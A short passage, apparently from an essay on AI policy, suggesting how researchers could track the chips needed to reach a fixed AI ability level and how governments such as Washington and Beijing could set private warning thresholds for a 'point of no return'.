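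Researchers could test Barnett's claim by choosing a fixed level of ability and measuring each year how many chips a team needs to reach it. Governments could estimate how many advanced chips are in unknown locations. Since nobody can see the point of no return, governments would have to choose a warning level beforehand and decide how to respond if they reach it. Washington and Beijing could each do this privately, without agreeing on any limit.
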